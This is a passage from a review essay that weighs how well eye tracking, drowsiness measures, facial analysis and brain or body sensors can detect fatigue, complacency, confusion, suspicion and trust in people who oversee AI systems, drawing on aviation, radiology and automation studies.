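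Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, judged that cameras, eye trackers, heart monitors and brain sensors were not accurate enough to match a human co-pilot. A co-pilot can notice closing eyes, sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical command, and can then ask the other pilot what is wrong. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, co-pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues propose that a monitoring system should do about as well. They also question whether PERCLOS, a measure of how much of the time the eyes are mostly closed, would be reliable in every cockpit, because the light changes and some pilots wear glasses or sunglasses.

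In the project's flight simulator, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Yet the pilots who were flying rated their workload as comfortable or lower and reported boredom throughout. The experiment was small, but it shows why a workload sensor could not replace a drowsiness sensor.

Fatigue is also a familiar problem in ordinary two-pilot flights. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, analysed survey responses from 6,300 pilots. Of the 4,161 who described a specific kind of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue, more than any other kind. Many had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. The survey went out through airlines and unions, and pilots with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the figure does not measure how often fatigue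 occurs.

According to the same report, a detector on a sensitive setting gives many false warnings, while one on a strict setting may give no reliable warning until the pilot has been asleep for several minutes. Inactivity at the controls is also an unreliable sign of fatigue, because a pilot may have nothing to do for long stretches of the cruise. In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a monitor that raised an alert when a pilot had not used certain systems for a set time. A trial with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that this was not enough to detect fatigue reliably, and that it might need to be combined with eye-movement data.

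*Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) also lists incapacitation sensors and algorithms as concerns. It is not entirely independent of the 2024 report, which Simons helped to write.

Work on drowsiness monitors for pilots continues. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the EU-funded HIPNOSIS project uses cockpit cameras to measure PERCLOS, blinks and head position. AIN (2025) reported that Honeywell, an aerospace company, has tried its own drowsiness monitor on tired employees. EASA wants to see such technology work on normal two-pilot flights before it considers relying on the technology for flights with one pilot.

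### What carries over to a desk

Sleepiness should be easier to monitor at a desk than in a cockpit, because the light is steadier and the person faces a screen. The study of air traffic controllers in Abe's review used a laptop's front camera. But overseers often look down to read, which lowers their upper eyelids, so a system would need a baseline of how each person's eyes look during normal reading.

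The slowness of PERCLOS also matters less for overseers than for drivers. A driver whose eyes close for three seconds may leave the road before a one-minute average has changed much, but when an overseer approves a contract at three in the morning, a colleague can usually reverse the decision the next day. Slowness still matters when an overseer must stop an AI agent before it takes an irreversible action.

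A check before the shift might be more practical than constant monitoring. Abe describes a two-week study of night-shift workers in which PERCLOS and blink duration, measured before a drive, were the best predictors of eye closures longer than half a second during the drive. These measures may not predict missed errors in a document as well, because a reader can miss an error while their eyes are open.

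On-call overseers face the same problem as the sleeping pilot. Grogginess can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking, and people tend to overestimate how well they have recovered, according to Rutten and colleagues' final report. Crews in the project's simulator showed no drop in performance after an early wake-up, but few crews were tested. An engineer woken by an urgent request from an AI agent may have to decide within those 35 minutes, and the time since waking would be a simpler warning sign than anything a camera could measure.

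None of this helps much with an overseer who is wide awake but no longer reading critically. A car can compare signs of drowsiness with a continuous record of steering, but an overseer may make only one decision every few minutes, and an approval looks the same whether or not the person thought about it. Railways have a similar problem with the dead man's switch, which train drivers must press regularly to show that they are alert. Drivers can come to press it automatically, which makes it less effective (Rutten et al., 2024). People may likewise approve an AI agent's requests out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue. A distraction camera like those in new cars would not flag them, because they are looking at the screen.

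## Can eye tracking show that an overseer has stopped checking?

Like a distraction camera, an eye tracker can confirm that an overseer is facing the screen, but it can also show whether she looked at the contract that an AI summarised or only at the summary. If she approves 50 summaries without once looking at a contract, she isn't necessarily complacent. Whether she should have looked depends on how often the summaries are wrong, which eye tracking can't measure.

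### How much checking is enough?

As Parasuraman and Manzey argued, complacency has to mean checking less than some standard requires. An eye tracker measures how often someone looks, but the standard has to be based on the system's error rate, the time and effort checking takes, and the harm a missed error would do.

Suppose that checking a summary takes 30 seconds and correcting a missed error takes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 2.5% of summaries contain an error (30/1,200 seconds). If 1% do, a check saves 12 seconds of correction on average, so an overseer who skips it is behaving sensibly. If 5% do, it saves 60 seconds and is worth making. Two overseers who skip checks could therefore have identical gaze recordings even though only one is complacent, because the other supervises a system that makes fewer errors. The overseer of the better system will still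 miss some errors, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency either.

This calculation assumes that checks always find errors. If they find only half, the break-even rate doubles to 5%. The time lost to a missed error matters even more. If it is ten hours instead of 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile even when only one summary in 1,200 is wrong.

An AI overseer seldom knows the system's error rate. Suppose she has carefully checked 100 summaries and found no errors. A system with a 2.5% error rate would produce 100 correct summaries in a row about 8% of the time, so she can't be confident that hers is any better. She would need 119 correct summaries in a row to bring that probability below 5%, and she might have to start again whenever the developer updated the model.

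People who watch several automated displays don't seem to adjust how much they look at each one based on its reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants divided their gaze about equally among the three throughout the experiment. The worst display failed six times as often as the best, so if failures mattered equally on all of them, participants probably gave the worst display too little attention relative to the best. Measuring only the total time they spent looking at the displays would not have revealed this.

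Participants in this experiment overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A likely reason is that a false alarm gives the overseer something to look at, whereas a miss leaves the screen looking normal. An overseer of AI would face the same difficulty with a summary that left out an important clause.

Failures become still harder to catch when they are very rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Those who failed to notice the mistakes came to trust the automation more, which was reasonable because the system seemed to them to have worked perfectly. But this means that an unnoticed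 error can make the next check seem less worthwhile.

The people who caught the mistakes looked at the central sensor feed for longer, and returned to it more often, than those who missed them. Those who noticed the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes centred on it. It's hard to know whether the scanning helped them notice, because half of that period came after the false alarm appeared, and someone who has just spotted a fault would naturally look around for its cause. To predict who will miss a fault, researchers would need to find a difference in gaze before the fault appears.

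### Pilots who looked and did nothing

Aviation trainers became interested in eye tracking after a series of accidents and near-accidents in which crews lost track of what the aircraft was doing. An industry safety team analysed 18 such events and found that in every one, the crew's attention had first moved away from the flight path. In the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, the crew didn't realise that the aircraft was losing speed on its approach.

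*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes several ways to turn a pilot's gaze into a measure of monitoring. The most common is the percentage of time that the pilot spends looking at each instrument, which can hide long gaps between looks. Over ten minutes, one pilot might look at the airspeed for 10 seconds in every minute, while another looks at it for 100 seconds and then ignores it for 500. Both spend a sixth of the time on it, but the second pilot could miss a dangerous loss of speed. The time since the last look, which the paper calls neglect latency, would distinguish them. An analyst can also measure whether the pilot looked at an indicator after it changed, which is closer to measuring whether the pilot checked it.

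Even looking at the right indicator at the right time may not help an overseer. In an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), 20 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers introduced faults into the automatic flight system. At one point, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it at its cruising altitude when it was due to descend. The display showed the mode's name.

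Four pilots made sure that the aircraft was in the correct mode before the descent. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode and did nothing about it, and seven apparently never looked. If an instructor had used eye tracking to flag pilots who hadn't looked, it would have identified the seven who were about to miss their descent without looking, but not the nine who had looked.

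Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. They may have looked at the label without taking it in, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do. Gaze data could not distinguish between the two, so the researchers asked the pilots how each of the related modes worked. A pilot who overlooked the label might benefit from a more noticeable display, while one who misunderstood it needs training, because looking at it more would not have helped. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant law could reread a faulty clause several times and still approve it.

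People can also look at one thing while thinking about another. Mumaw and Billman cite a study by Casner and Schooler (2015) in which pilots who should have been monitoring their instruments sometimes thought about something else. A pilot may stare at one display while trying to understand a complicated instruction over the radio. People can also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it. A gap in the gaze record therefore doesn't prove that a pilot missed a change, although it is probably better evidence when the change is in small text, which people can't read from the corner of the eye.

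### Looking without seeing

The visual counterpart of inattentional deafness is *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people followed part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice an unexpected event such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) cites several experiments in which people who missed the unexpected object had looked at it for about as long as people who noticed it.

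*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) measured how often this happens with warnings. The 26 participants were postgraduates with some training in monitoring airspace, not working air traffic controllers. Each watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted the aircraft that entered, landed and took off. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared one at a time in a separate part of the screen, each for ten seconds. Participants had to record the type of every warning they saw.

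The participants failed to record 437 warnings. They had never looked at 328 of these, so a simple rule that flagged unviewed warnings could have caught three quarters of the failures as they happened, without any theory about the participants' mental state. They had looked at the other 109, and the number and total length of their fixations on these did not differ detectably from those on the warnings they recorded correctly. The participants may have read some of the 109 but been too busy to record them.

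Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to sort warnings into four groups: never looked at, looked at but not recorded, recorded wrongly and recorded correctly. The best one was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this success was automatic, because the researchers had defined the first group as warnings with no fixations, and the number of fixations was one of the classifier's inputs.

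The harder task was to recognise warnings that people had looked at but not recorded. The classifier found 77% of them, and 85% of the warnings it put in this group belonged there. It relied heavily on the size of the eye movements, which were smaller when the participant didn't record the warning. However, recording a warning meant using another part of the screen, and the researchers analysed gaze up to the moment of recording. The larger movements may therefore have been partly due to people looking towards where they were about to respond. The classifiers of missed alarms in the glider simulator had a similar problem with button presses.

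Pupil measurements didn't clearly distinguish recorded from unrecorded warnings. The right pupil differed between them but the left did not, and Li and colleagues interpret the difference in opposite ways in different parts of the paper.

The 85% figure would also be much lower outside the test. The four groups in the test data were almost equal in size, but participants in the experiment received about 4,900 warnings and looked at only 109 without recording them. If the classifier kept the same error rates across those warnings, it would find 84 of the 109 but wrongly flag more than 200 others, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

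Kennedy used data from a NASA experiment to look for a sign of inattentional blindness in the pupil. Sixty non-pilots took part in the last five minutes of a simulated landing. One group only monitored the automation, a second steered while the automation controlled the speed, and a third controlled both. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway.

In the fully automated group, 12 of the 20 people failed to report the truck, compared with four in the partly automated group and eight in the manual group. Only the difference between full and partial automation was statistically significant. The fully automated group also reported the lowest workload, so a sensor that warned only of overload would not have helped them.

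Among the 50 participants with usable pupil recordings, each millimetre decrease in pupil diameter multiplied the odds of missing the truck by about four. The AUC was 0.694, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This result does not show that pupil size can predict who will miss something, despite the thesis's title. Kennedy measured pupils during the eight seconds after the truck began to move, to capture the response to seeing it. The sight of a truck on the runway could have widened the participants' pupils. To predict a miss, a warning system would need a difference that was present before the truck moved. If wide pupils are just a reaction to noticing the truck, narrow pupils might suggest that someone had missed it, but an AUC of 0.694 would mean many false alarms and many undetected misses.

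### Radiologists reading with AI

Radiologists are a closer comparison to other overseers of AI because they judge a program's output against evidence they can inspect themselves. Researchers can also choose images whose correct answer they know, and study radiologists' gaze when the AI is wrong.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a test of this kind, *Automation bias in action*, in July 2026. The ten participants read mammograms for the NHS breast-screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the study's images unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

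AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives results for 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool failed to mark a cancer. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool. The readers' eye movements changed far less. Their fixation rate fell about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, and the typical fixation shortened by about 4%, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

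Both changes were statistically significant and consistent with readers searching less carefully when the tool had marked nothing. But differences this small would be of little use for judging whether a particular reader had checked a particular mammogram properly, because readers and images probably vary by much more. The readers also always used the AI in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

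The tool's false alarms did much less harm. When it wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram, readers were more likely to judge the case correctly than they had been without it (39% compared with 21%). On one normal mammogram with three marks, six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did so with the tool, so they were not simply obeying it. As in the experiments with automated displays, people coped better with the machine's false alarms than with its omissions.

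Experience doesn't fully protect radiologists from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, which may have increased the effect.

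Two gaze studies found opposite changes in how much of the image radiologists searched, a measure that might be expected to fall when they rely too much on AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate, looked longer at the cancers and covered less of the breast. They may have been using their time more efficiently or neglecting areas that the AI had not marked. Coverage alone can't distinguish these explanations, which is another example of the missing standard problem.

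In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes that supposedly came from an AI and once without. The gaze analysis included only the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked a nodule or mass. With the boxes, the radiologists viewed 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image. They also looked at the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer.

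One radiologist relied heavily on the boxes, which these averages don't show. On 12 X-rays that had an abnormality, the imitation AI drew no boxes. This radiologist read eight of the 12 correctly without AI, but only two with the imitation AI. Both colleagues did slightly better with it than without.

On the correctly marked X-rays, the same radiologist's typical coverage of the lungs rose from 47% without boxes to 53% with them. Researchers usually recommend comparing a person's physiological signals with that person's own baseline, which here would suggest that the radiologist searched more thoroughly with the AI. A comparison with the other two radiologists, who covered about 74% and 86%, would have raised concern. With three radiologists and 12 images, this may be a coincidence, but it shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion.

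Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* that gaze changed more noticeably when the AI was wrong. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers gave them advice labelled as coming from an AI, and made that advice wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants could also open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for there.

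When the advice was wrong, participants without the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray about six times and spent 4.3 seconds on the X-ray. When it was right, they switched roughly a third less often and spent about a quarter less time on the X-ray, according to the researchers' statistical model. Participants with the card checked more, switching 8.5 times and spending 5.1 seconds on the X-ray when the advice was wrong.

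The experiment gives only weak evidence that gaze can reveal a false output, even though participants weren't told which advice was wrong. The wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, which may have been harder to read, and the researchers could adjust only roughly for difficulty. The averages also combine participants who rejected the wrong advice with those who accepted it, so much of the extra looking may have come from people who already doubted the advice and could have said so.

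The extra looking also did not reliably lead to the right answer. Participants rejected the wrong advice 51% of the time without the card and 57% with it, when random guessing on the yes-or-no question would have rejected it 50% of the time. Han and colleagues caution that switching back and forth may reflect uncertainty, a difficult image or a demanding interface as well as checking.

The experiment's software also recorded whether participants zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. Without the card, they accepted the advice in about 49% of the cases where it was wrong. In most of the cases where they accepted wrong advice, they had taken none of the recorded steps, although they could still have examined the X-ray by eye. In the rest, about 11% of all cases with wrong advice, they had looked more closely at the X-ray and still accepted the advice.

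## Can they reveal confusion or suspicion?

An overseer may look at the problematic clause in a contract, sense that something is wrong and approve the contract anyway, because she can't say what it is or has no time to find out. Her doubt may be confusion about what the AI has done or suspicion that it is misleading her. If a sensor could detect that doubt, somebody could ask her about it before the contract went out.

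### Pilots surprised by their own aircraft

In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, then one of the most automated airliners, for *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (1989). About 55% said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the plane. Researchers call this *automation surprise*. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a system startling its operator by doing something that doesn't fit the operator's mental model.

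Surprise can come late. In the Boeing 747 experiment, many pilots became surprised only when the aircraft failed to descend, so a confusion sensor would probably have had nothing to detect before then.

Once pilots do notice a conflict with the autopilot, their gaze changes. Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, tracked the eyes of 16 pilots in a moving simulator during such a conflict. The pilots searched their instruments excessively and inefficiently. The researchers' remedy was software that detected unannounced autopilot mode changes and displayed an explanation, without using eye tracking. They tried it with seven people.

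Software can do this for an autopilot because engineers know all its modes and the rules for switching between them. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI that summarises contracts, so there may be more reason to look for signs of confusion in the reader.

### Confused students and chart readers

Many attempts to detect confusion come from education, where a tutoring program could explain something again if it detected that a student was confused. *Facial Features for Affective State Detection in Learning Environments* (McDaniel, D'Mello and colleagues, 2007) studied videos of 28 students working with a computer tutor. Confused students tended to lower their brows and tighten their eyelids.

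However, people often disagree about what a student is feeling. In *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor* (2006), Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues asked students, their peers and two trained judges to label the emotions in such recordings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between students and peers was 0.08. Even between the trained judges, it was only 0.36. A classifier trained on the students' labels would therefore learn something different from one trained on the judges' labels, and it isn't obvious which would be right.

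In *Automatic Detection of Learning-Centered Affective States in the Wild*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2015) used webcams to detect pupils' emotions in a school computer room. The pupils played a physics game, often moving around and talking, while trained observers noted how they seemed to feel. When the researchers tested their software on new pupils, it detected confusion with an AUC of 0.649. It did much better on delight (0.867), perhaps because delighted pupils smile. An overseer at a desk would move and talk less than these teenagers, which should make detection easier, but she might also be less expressive.

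Gaze is an alternative signal. In *Predicting Confusion in Information Visualization from Eye Tracking and Interaction Data*, Lallé, Conati and Carenini (2016) had people use an interactive chart for comparing options and press a button whenever they felt confused, then trained a classifier on their eye and mouse movements. *A Neural Architecture for Detecting User Confusion in Eye-tracking Data* (Sims and Conati, 2020) describes a neural network trained on data from the same chart. The network improved the combined accuracy for confused and unconfused users by 22% over the earlier kind of classifier.

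*Confusion Prediction from Eye-Tracking Data* (Salminen, Nagpal and colleagues, 2019) reports higher figures, but they need more caution. The researchers identified confusion from what people said while thinking aloud. A classifier using only fixations was right more than 70% of the time, and adding each person's age and gender raised this to more than 90%. Age and gender don't change from one minute to the next, so they can't show when somebody becomes confused. But they can help a classifier recognise a person, so if the same people appeared in the training and test data, it may have learned who tended to get confused.

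Even an accurate detector of confusion would not identify the cause. An overseer might be confused because the summary contradicts itself, because she doesn't know the relevant law, or because the page is badly laid out. In the first case, her confusion is a sign that she is reading properly, and a manager would be wrong to treat it as a failing.

### How much can a frown reveal?

Software that reports confusion from a lowered brow infers a feeling from a movement. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenged this kind of inference in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Inferring anger from a scowl assumes that people usually scowl when they are angry, that they seldom scowl otherwise, and that both hold across situations and cultures. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support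 such assumptions well enough. People are often angry without scowling, and often scowl when they are only concentrating.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies. On average, people who felt one of the six emotions showed the full predicted expression only 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%.

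Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that the same data show a real association between emotions and the predicted expressions. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to go with particular kinds of events, and that about 70% of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world.

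Their 16 expressions included confusion, doubt and concentration, which matter more for overseers than the six in the earlier review. But the network learned from labels that people chose by looking at the faces, so it could recognise a face that an observer would call confused. Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

Both sides could be right, since an expression can have a real link to a feeling and still be poor evidence of it in a particular person. Suppose an overseer frowns during 30% of the minutes when she is confused and 10% of the minutes when she isn't. Confusion then makes her three times as likely to frown. But if she is confused for 10 minutes out of 100, she will frown during three of those minutes and nine of the other 90, so three quarters of her frowning will happen when she isn't confused.

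Confusion is likely to be hardest to distinguish from concentration in overseers, because their job requires them to concentrate and both states can lower the brow. A camera could show that an overseer frowned at a particular clause, but someone would have to ask the overseer to find out why.

### Suspicion and brain sensors

Suspicion is probably harder to detect than confusion because it includes a belief about someone's intentions. Bobko and colleagues' definition of suspicion includes extra mental work, such as thinking of alternative explanations for something that doesn't fit. Sensors can pick up some of that work, but I know of no bodily signal specific to perceiving ill intent. An overseer who wonders whether an AI has invented a court case could produce much the same recordings as one working through a difficult but honest summary.

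Suspicion also differs from distrust. Bobko and colleagues suggest that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. But a person who distrusts a system enough to reject all its output may not be suspicious, because she no longer has a question to settle. A sensor trained to detect distrust would not necessarily detect the moment when someone starts to have doubts.

In *Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions*, Hirshfield, Bobko and colleagues (2014) looked for signs of suspicion in people searching the web. Participants wore skin conductance sensors and fNIRS, the light-based brain measure, while the researchers made the computer malfunction in two ways. Changes in the recordings correlated with the suspicion and trust that participants reported afterwards. But malfunctions also annoy people and make a task harder, so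 the sensors may have registered frustration or effort.

The US Air Force then funded a larger programme on suspicion, which Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017) describe in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report*. One result was a 20-item questionnaire that measures how suspicious a person is at a given moment. The researchers gathered data on it from more than 300 people in one experiment and more than 400 in another.

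The programme also produced a prototype fNIRS device that uses a camera to measure the returning light from a distance, which would be much easier to use in an office than a headband. In the validation experiments, participants had blood flow to an arm or leg restricted, held their breath and did demanding tasks. These experiments could show that the device detected changes in blood oxygenation, but not that it could recognise suspicion.

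### Trust in a self-driving car

Researchers have studied trust in machines far more than suspicion. They usually define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

*Psychophysiological Modelling of Trust in Technology* (Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas, 2021) compared five kinds of sensor on 31 people riding in a simulated self-driving car. The car met 52 obstacles, at four levels of risk. At each one, participants could let the car handle it or take over with a joystick. The researchers counted a trial as low trust if the participant took over and as high trust otherwise.

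The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well it identified high-trust and low-trust trials in the test data.

| Sensor | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors together | 80.5% | 0.805 |
| EEG | 79.8% | 0.800 |
| Facial muscles | 61.6% | 0.563 |
| Skin conductance | 56.7% | 0.500 |
| Heart activity | 56.5% | 0.500 |
| Eye tracking | 55.4% | 0.493 |

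The skin and heart classifiers learned nothing useful. Other figures in the paper show that they gave the same answer on every trial, and they were right 57% of the time only because that answer was the more common one. Adding the other sensors to EEG barely helped, and 13 of the 14 measurements that the combined classifier used came from EEG.

The EEG classifier may have detected hand movements, which weakens the result. The researchers analysed the four seconds after each obstacle appeared, and participants who used the joystick began moving it after about four seconds on average. Many were therefore probably moving a hand, or preparing to, during the period analysed. Several of the chosen EEG measurements also came from electrodes above the part of the brain that controls the hands. The glider pilots' button presses raised the same problem.

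Using the joystick isn't the same as distrusting the car, either. Participants used it more when the risk was higher, and somebody who mostly trusts a car may still take over when a crash would be serious. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of methods, notes that, conversely, a busy person may rely on a machine without trusting it much. The review also reports mixed evidence for heart rate as a measure of trust and little success with heart-rate variability.

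The same review is more favourable to eye tracking, because people tend to look more often at a system they don't trust. The poor eye-tracking result in the driving game doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the four-second window was short and the classifier mostly used measurements such as pupil diameter and eye position, which don't directly show how often a participant checked on the car. Eye tracking can directly measure how often people check on a system, but their distrust still has to be inferred from that.

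### Trust ratings every 45 seconds

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, asked participants about their trust instead of inferring it from their behavior. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that examined satellite data for signs of troop movements. They could accept its classifications or check the underlying images. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and they rated their trust on a sliding scale. Four sessions on different days produced 2,304 ratings.

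Participants wore six kinds of sensor, covering the brain, heart, breathing, skin and eyes. The researchers also recorded what participants clicked and gave them personality questionnaires. The model kept an average of about 320 of the 680 measurements, some of which came in several versions.

The model predicted ratings from trials it had not seen with a Q² of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average rating. The typical error was about 13% of the length of the scale, ranging from 7% for the most predictable participant to 21% for one whose trust changed sharply.

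In each session, Rindfuss and colleagues held back one of a participant's six trials for testing and trained the model on the other five. The training data therefore included ratings from the same person, on the same day, working with the same system. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings, so a model that repeated each person's average for the day might also have done well. The researchers do not report that comparison. They do report that the model performed worse on people who were not in its training data, so a new overseer would first have to spend some time answering questions about trust.

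It is also unclear how much the sensors contributed. The model could also draw on how often participants agreed with the system, how long they spent reviewing its work, and how much they said they had relied on it. It kept 11 of the 16 measurements in this group, a larger share than for any sensor. Isolating the sensors' contribution would require comparing the full model with one that used only participants' clicks and answers. The researchers propose tests with fewer sensors as future work.

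Wearing six sensors all day is impractical anyway, as Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge. They hope that one or two might eventually be enough.

The US Army has looked for simpler indicators. In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) examined about 300 physiological and behavioural variables from soldiers in a vehicle simulator. Trust in the autonomous systems correlated with heart rate, breathing rate, variation in pupil size and several EEG measures, among others. But even if none of the 300 variables were related to trust, about 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold for each trust score. Crowell and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and plan to test the most promising variables in experiments that vary how much people trust the system.

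*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (2021) reviewed 11 brain studies. Most of the experiments were small and tightly controlled, and most used computer programs that gave advice or detected something. According to the review, the results may not apply to other technology, and a supposed trust signal may partly reflect workload, because trust tends to fall as workload rises.

### Watching a machine make mistakes

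A more specific approach measures how the brain responds when a machine gets something wrong. When people make an error themselves, their EEG shows a negative wave within about a tenth of a second, followed by a positive one. The negative wave seems to reflect automatic error detection, while the positive wave probably relates to becoming aware of the error. Similar waves appear when people watch someone else make a mistake.

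De Visser and colleagues tested whether this also happens with algorithms. Their participants, 19 of whom provided usable data, watched four simulated algorithms judge whether an arrow pointed left or right. A light on one side of the screen showed each answer, so mistakes were obvious. Two of the algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, the researchers described one algorithm as written by top programmers and the other as written by poor ones.

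Both waves appeared when the algorithms made mistakes. The positive wave, called the *oPe*, was larger for mistakes by more reliable algorithms, averaging 6.3 microvolts for errors by the 90% algorithms and 3.6 for errors by the 60% algorithms. The descriptions of the programmers did not affect it. Participants' trust ratings quickly came to reflect how well each algorithm performed.

The oPe also tended to be larger when people reported more trust, although the relationship was weak. One might expect the opposite from a signal of distrust. The oPe was probably larger because a mistake is more surprising from a system that has usually been right. People trusted the more reliable algorithms more, and those algorithms also made mistakes less often, so reliability alone could have produced the correlation. A strong response to an error might show that an overseer had trusted the system until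 then, but not whether she will trust it afterwards.

Even the direction of this relationship has caused confusion. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes a stronger response as a sign of lower trust, but de Visser and colleagues found that it indicated higher trust. An engineer who relied on the review could build a monitor that reports low trust when trust is high and high trust when it is low.

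A later experiment reproduced only part of the result. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) asked 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories to watch a simulated algorithm identify letters. The early negative wave did not appear. The algorithm's mistakes again produced an oPe, but the size of the oPe did not depend on the algorithm's reliability. A later positive wave, 500 to 700 milliseconds after the answer, was larger for errors by the more reliable algorithm. In one of the four conditions, people with a smaller late wave reported more trust.

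The two experiments differed in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Stites and colleagues used letters instead of arrows and measured the waves at different times. They also showed each participant fewer errors. Each participant saw two blocks with a 90% accurate algorithm, with 16 errors in each block, while de Visser and colleagues had about 43 usable errors for each of their two 90% algorithms. With fewer errors to average, a real difference is easier to miss. But an overseer of a good AI system would also see few errors, so a signal that appears only after averaging dozens of them would be of little use in judging a single output.

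Stites and colleagues also tested whether a warning would change participants' responses. In some blocks the algorithm was better at one letter than the other, and the researchers told half the participants which one. The information affected neither their brain responses nor their trust ratings. Participants in both experiments apparently judged the algorithms by the performance they observed.

That was possible because anyone could see whether the answer was right. An overseer who reads a false but plausible summary can't immediately tell whether it is right. Her brain may respond to an error that she notices, but she could then report it herself. A sensor would add more if the body also reacted to errors that people miss, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

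Researchers have already used error responses from single trials to correct a robot arm reaching for the wrong target. There too, the person watching could see which target was right.

### When the sensor only repeats the answer

Most of this research treats people's self-reports as the truth. Students said they were confused, chart readers pressed a button, and supervisors of the satellite system moved a slider. If an overseer would rate her trust at 3 out of 10, a perfect sensor trained on such ratings would also report 3 out of 10, and asking her would be cheaper than using the sensor.

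Sensors could still have advantages over questions. A question interrupts the work, and de Visser and colleagues point out that thinking about how much you trust something can change how much you trust it. A pilot or factory worker may also give the answer their employer wants to hear. So if a sensor and a questionnaire disagree, the sensor might be right, but an experiment that used the questionnaire as the truth would count every disagreement as a sensor error.

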